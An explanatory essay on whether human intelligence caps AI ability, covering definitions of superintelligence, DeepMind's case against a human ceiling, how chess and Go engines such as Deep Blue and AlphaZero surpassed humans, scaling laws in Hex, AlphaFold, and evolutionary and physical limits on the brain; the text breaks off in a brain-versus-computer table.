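# From superhuman performance at single tasks to general superintelligence, and whether human intelligence is a limit

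## The argument and what it is meant to show

In artificial intelligence (AI), a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. People who argue that it is possible often start from existing systems, such as the programs that beat every human at chess and Go. They reason that these programs show human ability is not an upper limit, and that machines could come to surpass people at nearly everything else.

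In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good observed that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Many later writers start from the definition in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

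### Narrow, general and superintelligent

A narrow system, such as a chess engine, performs one task or a small family of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its makers never built it for. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) adds that a narrow system needs retraining before it can do anything new, while a general one can pick up new tasks as it works. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, count as general on this test. Aguirre argues that predicting text well takes many different abilities, so he thinks it is a mistake to call these models narrow because their basic training consists of predicting the next word.

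Generality comes in degrees. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed rating AI systems separately on performance (how well they do) and generality (how many things they do) in *Position: Levels of AGI*, but they gave generality only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) preferred five levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the two-way split treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. It seems safest to treat "narrow" and "general" as ends of a scale.

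Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a less settled meaning. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Others set a much higher standard. Aguirre's "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single human can do.

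Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints alongside competing definitions, covers any mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), discussing a similar wording of Bostrom's, pointed out that computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess. Without the breadth requirement, all of those computers would qualify as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues also require breadth but set a higher standard of performance, defining superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They explicitly exclude DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its protein-structure program AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one domain.

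At some tasks, people can already perform as well as possible. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and no intellect can improve on that. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. To allow for such tasks, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, requires a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

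### Superhuman compared with whom

Superhuman performance at a single task means performing it better than the best human. This definition is inexact unless it specifies who that human is and what tools they may use.

Classifications differ even when the comparison is with a single unaided person. The top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme, "superhuman", requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, and the level below, "virtuoso", requires it to reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adapts that scheme and classifies Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a virtuoso. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites the same machine as an early superhuman system. Yudkowsky's vocabulary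 helps a little by separating "weakly superhuman" (better than all humans most of the time) from "strongly superhuman" (better than all of them by a significant margin). Neither term means that the system makes the better decision every time. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position that a human immediately recognizes as a draw but that Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player, scores as a win.

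In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what share of the sample each system outperforms. They mention a stronger test, matching the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. Their method therefore suits claims about AGI, in the sense of a typical person's level, much better than claims about the best human alive, since a representative sample may include no specialists in the task being tested.

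The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. Burnell and colleagues want the people in the baseline to have the same tools as the AI system, because a test of historical memory, for example, measures only search skill if one side can look up the answers. But a person who may consult a chess engine plays at least as well as the engine, so the engine is superhuman only compared with players who can't use it. Genewein and colleagues note that humans could even match a superintelligence at any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. To rule this out, they require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, limited to the technology and culture of 2010. It must also finish sooner, say by a factor of ten or more.

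That standard compares machines with an organization the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, whereas Bostrom in 1998 compared them with "the best human brains". He denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences because, although they can do some things no individual can, they perform worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A machine much smarter than any living scientist would meet Bostrom's standard even if it got less done than science as a whole, but it would fail the 2026 one. Fortune (2024) reported a still more demanding standard from OpenAI, which has talked about superintelligence as a system more intelligent than all humans put together. Aguirre credits "full" AGI with the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts, and reserves the term superintelligence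 for systems beyond that. People may therefore disagree about whether AI will "exceed humans" only because they use different standards.

### DeepMind's case against a human ceiling

A human ceiling would be a level at which AI ability stopped improving once it had matched the best humans. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues, who work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, stated that their research plan assumes, among other things, that no such ceiling exists. They supported this assumption with three claims, which rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

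One argument is that AI has already reached superhuman performance at several tasks, among them chess, Go and the prediction of protein structures. This is an existence proof, since a single clear case refutes the claim that machines never surpass humans, however many other tasks they fail at. But the proof establishes little on its own. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that computers have long outperformed people at floating-point arithmetic, which tells us little about the limits of intelligence. The newer cases are stronger evidence because the tasks are harder. Go is substantially more challenging than chess, and AlphaGo used vastly more computation than Deep Blue.

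Another claim is that AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue could only play chess. The language model GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do basic arithmetic, and its successors could also program, do more advanced mathematics and interpret images, often without training for the particular task. Shah and colleagues therefore expect superhuman ability to appear at more and more tasks. The trend could stop, however, and when they wrote, the superhuman systems on their list were narrow, while the general systems were, by their own account, mostly well below human experts. Their best example of a system that was both general and highly capable was OpenAI's o1 model, which performed at an expert level but some way short of superhuman. It reached the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming questions and beat PhD-level accuracy on graduate science questions.

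The gap has since narrowed. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The 2026 results they list include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and an autonomous search that found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. They expect the first AGI to be already superhuman at many tasks when it matches the median human at the rest.

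The last claim is that nobody has produced a principled reason for progress to stop at human level. Shah and colleagues looked for one and found none, which they call "somewhat anecdotal" evidence. The weight of this evidence depends on how likely their search was to find such a reason if one existed, which is hard for outsiders to judge. They also give two positive reasons to doubt that progress will stop there. First, several superhuman systems use methods very different from human ones, so the limits of human methods need not apply to them. Second, AI capability has so far risen with computing power, which developers can continue to increase.

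These considerations make it seem odd for progress to stop at human level *because* it is human level, but they don't rule out a stop near that level for an unrelated reason. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems, but they suggest that diminishing returns or hard limits on computation might determine the level that machines reach. They also allow that the current approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, which someone could expect while accepting all three of DeepMind's claims.

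Shah and colleagues made the assumption in order to plan safety research. A plan that relies on humans supervising AI fails badly if the AI becomes more capable than its supervisors, so a serious possibility of this is enough for planning, though a forecast would need stronger evidence. They leave superintelligence itself to later work and aim their plan at systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

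### Four conclusions

People draw at least four different conclusions from this, and often shift between them. To write them out, let $H(t)$ be the best human score on a task $t$, and let $M(t)$ be the best possible score. The task has headroom when $M(t) > H(t)$. Let $S(t)$ be the score of an AI system $S$, which may be any system that somebody could eventually build.

1. *Some tasks have no human ceiling.* There is a task $t$ and a system $S$ with $S(t) > H(t)$.
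2. *No task with headroom has a human ceiling.* For every $t$ with $M(t) > H(t)$, there is a system $S$ with $S(t) > H(t)$.
3. *A broadly superhuman system is possible.* There is one system $S$ with $S(t) > H(t)$ for virtually every $t$ that has headroom.
4. *Present methods will produce one.* The system in (3) is among those that current techniques will in fact yield.

Chess is enough to establish (1) but not (2), because the tasks at which machines have passed people are not a random sample of tasks. They tend to come with a clear score, such as a won game or a protein structure that a laboratory can measure. Aguirre says that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat humans at it. If that is right, it covers many tasks, but not work that is neither discrete nor well defined, like deciding which research question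 deserves the next ten years. Nor does the existence of a better answer mean that anyone can build a machine that finds it. An argument for (2) needs a reason why human level is nothing special, and that reason must apply to tasks nobody has tried yet.

The step from (2) to (3) is larger than it looks. It goes from "for every task there is a system" to "there is a single system for all tasks", and every lock can have a key without there being a master key. One could collect a narrow superhuman system for each task and add a dispatcher that picks the right one. Expense aside, this would work for a fixed list of tasks. But a general system also has to cope with tasks that weren't on the list, so the collection would need some way to produce new competence on demand, which is most of what people mean by generality. (3) therefore requires either skill that carries over from one task to another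 or a method of acquiring new skills that works nearly everywhere. Full superintelligence also requires a large margin over humans, which depends on how far above human performance the tasks allow a system to go.

Claim (3) is weaker than (2) in one respect, because "virtually every" allows exceptions. Someone who thinks humans will always be better at a few tasks can therefore reject (2) and accept (3) without contradiction. One can also argue for (3) directly, from what brains are and how they came about, without relying on chess.

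Finally, (3) concerns what could exist, while (4) is a prediction about particular techniques. Shah and colleagues support the prediction with a separate assumption, that the current paradigm continues. They use "paradigm" to mean adding computation and data, using them through learning and search, and improving algorithms. (Their summary combines the two assumptions, saying they see no fundamental blockers at human level "under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted)".) Their defence of the separate assumption looks about five years ahead, to 2030, and answers two objections, that progress will hit a wall and that some other approach will take over. They would be surprised if further scaling brought no meaningful gains, though they grant that this could happen. Even if they are right, those gains might not extend to virtually every task.

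The word "will" in (4) also assumes that people will keep developing AI. Aguirre writes that human intelligence is "by no means a limit", which is (3) or close to it, but the essay's purpose is to persuade governments to stop (4) from coming true.

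## How machines pass the best humans at one task

The clearest evidence for claim (1), that human skill does not limit how well machines can do some tasks, comes from board games. Developers have published how the winning programs work, so readers can check whether human skill would set a limit at any step.

### Search with an evaluation function

A chess program has to choose a move without knowing how the game will end, because there are far too many lines of play to follow each one to its end. If each position allows about 30 legal moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means examining $30^6$, or roughly 730 million, lines of play. Programs therefore stop at some depth and score the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is better off and by how much.

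Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the classic design. They use Stockfish as their example and note that Deep Blue had a very similar architecture. The evaluation function adds up weighted features:

$$v(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position, each $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as material, pawn structure or king safety, and each weight $w_i$ expresses how much that feature matters. People chose the features, and they set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had more than 8,000 features.

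To choose a move, the program assumes that each side will pick whatever is best for itself. A move is therefore worth as much as the position after the opponent's best reply, which in turn depends on the best answer to that reply, and so on down to the depth where the program stops searching and applies the formula. The program can skip most lines. Suppose it has found a move that keeps it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. If it then tries another move and finds a reply that loses its queen, it can reject that move without checking the other replies, because the opponent could choose that one. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never makes the final choice worse, and in the best case it cuts the 730 million lines to about 54,000. The reduction depends on examining good moves first, so engines contain many rules of thumb for ordering moves.

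A grandmaster judges a single position far better than a formula that counts pieces. But the count is a much better guide when it is made ten moves ahead, after the consequences of a combination have shown up as captured pieces. A program that searches ahead can therefore play strongly with crude judgement, which is how programmers could build a machine that beats people who know far more about chess than the programmers do. In May 1997 Deep Blue, running on custom-built chess chips, beat Kasparov 3½–2½.

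People supplied all of Deep Blue's features, so human knowledge might still set some kind of limit. Go seemed to support this idea, since nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for it, and for decades professionals beat Go programs even after giving them large head starts.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo replaced the handwritten formula with neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (parameters) that training adjusts. Its early versions first trained on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). AlphaGo Zero learned without those games, by playing against itself (self-play). AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero repeats four steps.

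1. *A network proposes moves.* Given a position $s$, the network outputs a pair $(\mathbf{p}, v)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ assigns a probability to each move, and $v$ estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.
2. *A tree search improves on the proposal.* The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network scores. Along the way it favours moves that the network considers likely, that have scored well so far and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
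3. *The program plays the game out.* It picks moves for both sides according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. At the end, the rules determine the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. *The network trains on the outcome.* The training algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the estimate $v$ approaches the actual result, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The process then repeats from the first step with the updated network.

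Suppose the network gives a winning sacrifice a probability of only 5%. A few simulations try it and reach positions that score well, so further simulations return to it until it accounts for 60% of the total. Training then moves the network's probability from 5% towards 60%. In later games the network gives the sacrifice a high probability from the start, and the search can use its simulations to examine the moves that follow. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) calls this amplification. The network plays better with the search than without it, so it can learn from games played with the search.

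This works even from a random start, when the network's estimates are worthless, because some simulations near the end of a game reach checkmate. The program then uses the actual result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. The estimates can therefore become accurate first for late positions, and then for the earlier positions that lead to them.

This loop doesn't depend on human skill or records of human games. In the formula for $l$, the result $z$ comes from the rules, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ comes from the search, and $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ come from the network. Training doesn't change when the program passes the world champion, because nothing in the loop compares it with human players. Silver and Hassabis say the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". A version that DeepMind trained on human games learned faster at first but ended up weaker, so human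 games may even hold a program back.

Even without a human limit, a program may still not reach human level. The loop stalls if the search stops finding improvements or if the network is too small to learn them. In all of Jones's training runs on the board game Hex, performance rose for a while and then levelled off. Such a plateau can be far below perfect play.

The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that human knowledge might also have entered through what the programmers knew about building machines for games like Go. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero received only the rules, a grid-shaped input to match the board, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much the program experiments) and a maximum game length. The network design suited Go, where the rules are the same all over the board, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns only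 go forwards. DeepMind nevertheless used the same design for all three games. That answers much of Marcus's worry, though all three are two-player games on a grid, with nothing hidden from either player.

### The match results

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in 2018, reports the final AlphaZero results. The table lists them alongside the earlier matches. A TPU is a Google chip designed for neural networks.

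| System | Opponent | Result | Training | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ | None by self-play; handwritten features | Custom chess chips |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Lee Sedol, 18-time world champion | 4–1 | Months, starting from human games | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee | 100–0 | 3 days | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the top-ranked player Ke Jie | 89–11 | 40 days | 4 TPUs |
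| AlphaZero, chess (2018) | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 9 hours | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero, shogi (2018) | Elmo, a champion program | Won 91.2% of games | 12 hours | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018) | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games | 13 days | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

AlphaZero's short training times are a little misleading. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games and another 16 to train the networks, so nine hours of chess training took about 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip. AlphaZero played 44 million games in those nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

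AlphaZero first beat Stockfish in a 100-game match at one minute per move, with 28 wins and 72 draws. The conditions in 2018 were closer to a real tournament's, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings, and it still won the match with only a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. It is hard to say which algorithm was better, because Stockfish couldn't use TPUs and AlphaZero's design depended on them, so no hardware was neutral. This matters little to whether human skill is a limit, since both programs were far stronger than any person.

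AlphaZero and Stockfish surpassed the best human chess players in different ways. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. They estimate that a human grandmaster considers a few hundred per decision. Stockfish evaluated positions roughly and made up for it by searching a huge number of them, while AlphaZero needed far less search because its network picked out the promising moves. AlphaZero rediscovered the common human chess openings, which suggests that people had understood a good deal of the game correctly. In shogi, however, it rarely played one of the two most popular human openings, and the champion Yoshiharu Habu remarked that some of its king moves went against shogi theory.

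### How large the gap is

AlphaZero reached these results against other programs, so the comparison with people has to go through ratings. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which one can calculate the expected score between two players, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

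An engine rated 3643 would be 761 points ahead of a human rated 2882, the highest human rating on record according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Since $10^{-761/400} \approx 0.0125$, the engine's expected score would be $1/1.0125$, or about 98.8%. In a hundred games, the human could expect just over one point, or roughly two draws and 98 losses. An engine rated 3558, the best rating AI Impacts found for July 2020, would have an expected score of 98.0% against the same human.

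These percentages are less exact than they look, because engine and human ratings come from separate pools. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between engines and people could determine the offset between the two scales, and there has been no major match between them since 2006. If the engine ratings are 200 points too high relative to human ones, the 98.8% falls to 96.2%, and if they are 200 points too low, it rises to 99.6%. The players would be equal only if the engine ratings were a full 761 points too high, which is very hard to believe now that a chess program on a phone can beat the strongest players.

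Jones also points out that Elo assumes that if $A$ tends to beat $B$ and $B$ tends to beat $C$, then $A$ tends to beat $C$, which is false in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings can therefore hide specific weaknesses, and people have found some in superhuman game programs. Draws also narrow the rating gaps between the strongest players. AlphaZero lost only 6 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, but because 839 were draws, its score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of only about 52 points. The same calculation for shogi gives a lead of about 400 points.

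### Passing through the human range

Chess engines did not slow down as they approached the level of the best humans, which they would have done if that level were a ceiling. AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level (a rating of around 800) to superhuman level, and had improved for about 11 more years by 2020. In those 11 years they gained 676 points, about a third of the distance from beginner level to the human record. They gained roughly 42 points a year on average up to that record and 61 points a year beyond it. These averages mix separate rating pools and ever faster hardware, so the apparent speed-up may not be real, but they show no slowdown.

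The date when chess programs passed the best humans depends on the standard used. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov with special hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* plots each year's leading program for ordinary computers. Its ratings start at 1631 in 1984, and the engine Shredder 9 passes human level by 2005. AI Impacts' figures imply a date around 2009.

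Other games also took decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. For StarCraft, a strategy video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates about 21 years from beginner to high professional level. Image classification programs improved faster, going from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in only three years (AI Impacts, 2020).

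Some people were surprised by how slowly machines crossed the range of human ability. The blog Slate Star Codex contrasts this with Yudkowsky's argument that AI might cross that range almost overnight, because the difference between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. One possible explanation is that weak human players play chess about as badly as anyone can, because brains evolved for other things, so the human range covers nearly the whole scale. Another is that a program can be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, so its average stays in the human range for years. Slate Star Codex accepts neither explanation fully. Driving, for example, relies on perception and movement, which brains did evolve for, yet progress there also seemed to stall for a while between the level of the worst human drivers and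 that of the best.

A single training run can cross the range of human skill very fast. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating Stockfish in four hours, but inventing the method and building the hardware for it took decades. Anyone who uses the history of games to forecast progress on other tasks therefore has to choose between these two speeds, based on whether the methods for those tasks already exist.

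### Playing strength and computing power

Jones measured how playing strength depends on computation in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. Hex suits this purpose because changing the board size changes the difficulty, and because the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training, and had the snapshots play about 700 million games. The rating scale put perfect play at zero, so weaker players had negative ratings.

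Between random play and perfect play, the best rating that a given amount of training computation could buy was close to

$$\text{Elo} \approx 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and $n$ is the length of the board's side. Ten times the computation thus adds about 500 points. Setting the rating to zero gives the computation needed for perfect play, which grows by a factor of $10^{430/510} \approx 7$ each time the side gets one cell longer. With twice as much computation as its opponent, a program won about two games in three.

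The curve is flat at the bottom, where a program has too little computation to beat random play, and at the top, where no improvement is possible. Between these parts, it doesn't bend at human level or anywhere else. Jones had thought there might be sudden jumps, perhaps when a network learned some key idea, but found none. Computation during play and computation during training could also substitute for each other. With ten times more training, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength.

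Jones cautioned that this smoothness might be specific to Hex, which has simple rules, but it has since been found in other games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. To check that it was not a side effect of rating AlphaZero programs against one another, they recalculated the effect of network size using only games that involved solver programs, and the result was almost identical. Such regularities let developers work out in advance how much computation they need for a given strength, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes. All of these games are much simpler than chess or Go, though, and the figure of 500 points need not apply elsewhere.

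This kind of relation would partly explain the slow climb through the human range. Each equal gain in rating requires multiplying the computation, so when hardware gets faster by a constant factor every few years, ratings rise at a steady rate, and a wide range of human ability takes decades to cross. Each gain also takes more computation than the last, at every level and not especially at the human one.

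### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein structure better than humans can, without self-play. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Laboratories can measure the shape with experiments such as X-ray crystallography, but these are often slow and difficult. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It learned mainly from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured.

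AlphaFold learned to match measured protein shapes. The measurements don't depend on how well anyone can predict a shape, so a program trained on them can become more accurate than any human predictor. If DeepMind had trained AlphaFold to reproduce biologists' predictions instead, it would have learned their mistakes along with their knowledge. In this respect, the measurements play the same role as the game result $z$ in the AlphaZero loop. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems can work directly with representations of domains that people have no natural feel for, and they credit AlphaFold with an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any human's.

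Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold can't produce more data by playing against itself, so it is limited by how many proteins laboratories have studied and how accurately. It is also superhuman in a narrower sense, because it outperforms only people who predict a protein's shape without doing the experiment. Researchers still judge its predictions against experimental results.

### What these tasks have in common

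Chess, Go and shogi share four features that made these methods work:

- *Clear rules.* The program can tell exactly which moves are legal and what position each one leads to.
- *A cheap simulator.* A computer can play millions of games in hours, and a blunder costs nothing.
- *An exact score.* The rules determine who won, with no need for anyone's opinion.
- *Headroom.* Unlike at tic-tac-toe, the best humans are well short of perfect play.

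Not every success needed all four. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned without being given the rules, but it still needed a game to practise on and a result at the end. AlphaFold had no fast simulator and relied on a large stock of measured answers. An exact score and headroom are harder to do without, because the score defines what counts as an improvement and headroom makes improvement possible.

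The conditions also have to hold for each new task. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

People need much the same conditions to become experts. Kaj Sotala's 2016 preprint *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human expertise and reports that reliable intuition requires a domain with stable regularities, long practice, and quick, unambiguous feedback. Chess masters, weather forecasters and livestock judges have all of these and become very good. Experience does little to improve the performance of intelligence analysts, who often never find out whether they were right, or stockbrokers, who try to predict share prices that have almost no usable regularities. This suggests that human experts in such fields may be fairly easy to beat. But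 a program learning an intelligence analyst's job by AlphaZero's method would face the same lack of feedback, with no value of $z$ to train on.

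## Why the human brain is unlikely to be the best possible mind

Much intellectual work has no game result or laboratory measurement to train a machine on. The usual reason for thinking that machines could exceed people at that work too is that the brain is a physical organ that evolved under severe constraints. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if no other physical system could think better.

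### What natural selection favoured

Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving offspring, so it favours better thinking only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) describe these drawbacks in *The Wisdom of Nature*, which examines when medicine could improve on the human body. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's mass but uses about 20% of the energy, and in newborns it uses about 60%. Walking upright limits the size of the birth canal, which in turn limits the size of a baby's head. The brain could instead grow more after birth, but the longer childhood this requires would have been very risky for hunter-gatherers.

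For any proposed improvement, Bostrom and Sandberg ask why people haven't already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer, all of which apply to a machine mind. Circumstances may have changed, as they have for anyone with plenty of food and access to a Caesarean section. People may want something that selection never favoured, such as proofs of theorems. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. It works by small changes that each have to survive, so it can get stuck at a design that no small change improves. It is also limited to materials that bodies can grow. No animal has evolved a transistor, for example, and an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the further examples of diamond tooth enamel and a titanium skeleton.

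Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with that last kind of answer, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't do with the best equipment. Engineers could therefore find the human brain very hard to surpass even if it is far from the best possible mind.

Bostrom's best-known version of the argument is about timing. In *Science AMA series*, a 2014 question-and-answer session, he called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The idea is that intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, whose brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so the first species clever enough for civilization would have been only just clever enough. After that, culture changed so much faster than genes that evolution had no time to make us much more intelligent.

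It may be an exaggeration to say that humans are only just intelligent enough for civilization. People had brains of about the modern size for perhaps 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Natural selection could have produced bigger brains over those thousands of generations and didn't, so the human level may be where selection stopped favoring more intelligence, and not merely a threshold our ancestors crossed. But if the need for food and the difficulty of childbirth set that limit, we can infer little from it about machine minds, which face neither constraint.

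### Differences among people

Human brains are similar in size and design, but people's abilities differ greatly. The political scientist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Greece leaving the European Union. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports the results on an error scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. In the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. The best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. These "superforecasters" mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

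Tetlock's project selected the superforecasters because they had scored well, so luck probably explains part of the first-year gap. But luck doesn't usually last, and by the end of the second year their score had improved to 0.07. An ordinary person's forecasts are therefore well short of what a human brain can manage. This is weaker evidence about the best forecasters, who might be close to a limit. But it does show that fairly small differences in brains or habits of thought can make a large difference to results, which would be odd if the basic human design already extracted nearly everything from the available information.

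Bostrom argues, as Yudkowsky does, that the range of human intelligence is narrow. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, quoted by Haas (2015), he placed the village idiot close to Einstein and a superintelligence far beyond both. The human range may be narrow for minds in general, but it is not narrow in chess, where programs took decades to cross it.

### Calculations that put the brain near a limit

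Some researchers have argued that the human brain is close to optimal. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, compared the grey and white matter in brains of different sizes. Grey matter holds the neurons and their local connections, and white matter holds the long fibres that link distant regions. Among monkeys, apes and humans, doubling the size of the brain doubles the grey matter but multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. White matter is 9% of the brain of a pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% of a human's. In a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres it would be about half. As brains get larger, long fibres therefore take up a greater share of the volume, and signals have further to travel. Hofman calculates that processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres and concludes that humans "have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". That conclusion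 seems somewhat at odds with the calculation, since the peak is at two to three times the size of a modern brain.

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, used engineering methods to reach a similar conclusion, that the human brain is at or near the limit for any system built from neurons. They found that heat alone would not prevent a brain from being ten times as wide, because blood carries the heat away, but a bigger brain has to give up a larger share of its volume to blood vessels. Signals are a more serious problem, because a nerve fibre has to be thicker to carry them faster, and thick fibres leave less room for everything else. They estimated that a brain with two or four times the volume would process information only about 15% better, and one with eight times the volume would do 12% worse.

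These calculations give a good reason not to expect much from simply enlarging the brain, but they don't cover better ways of using it. Cochrane and colleagues define intelligence by how much memory a system can consult in a given time and how fast it takes in information, and they explicitly leave out whether it uses clever algorithms. Two brains with the same size and wiring would therefore count as equally intelligent even if only one of them had learned algebra. Bostrom and Sandberg report a correlation of about 0.33 between people's brain size and cognitive ability. Squaring this gives 0.11, so size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ability.

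The limits also come from particular details of brain tissue, such as the width of an electrical pulse in a nerve fibre and the space that blood vessels take up. Heat and wiring constrain computers too, but the size of those constraints is very different, and designers can put the cooling equipment in a separate building. Cochrane and colleagues restrict their conclusion to "current cellular carbon technology" and describe silicon as a competitor whose capability is still growing exponentially.

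### Brains and computers in numbers

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a comparison from Bostrom's 2014 book. Most of the figures below come from that comparison. The sizes in the third row follow from the signal speeds, and the power figures are rough estimates.

| | Human brain | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Top rate of a single element | About 200 firings per second | About 2 billion cycles per second |
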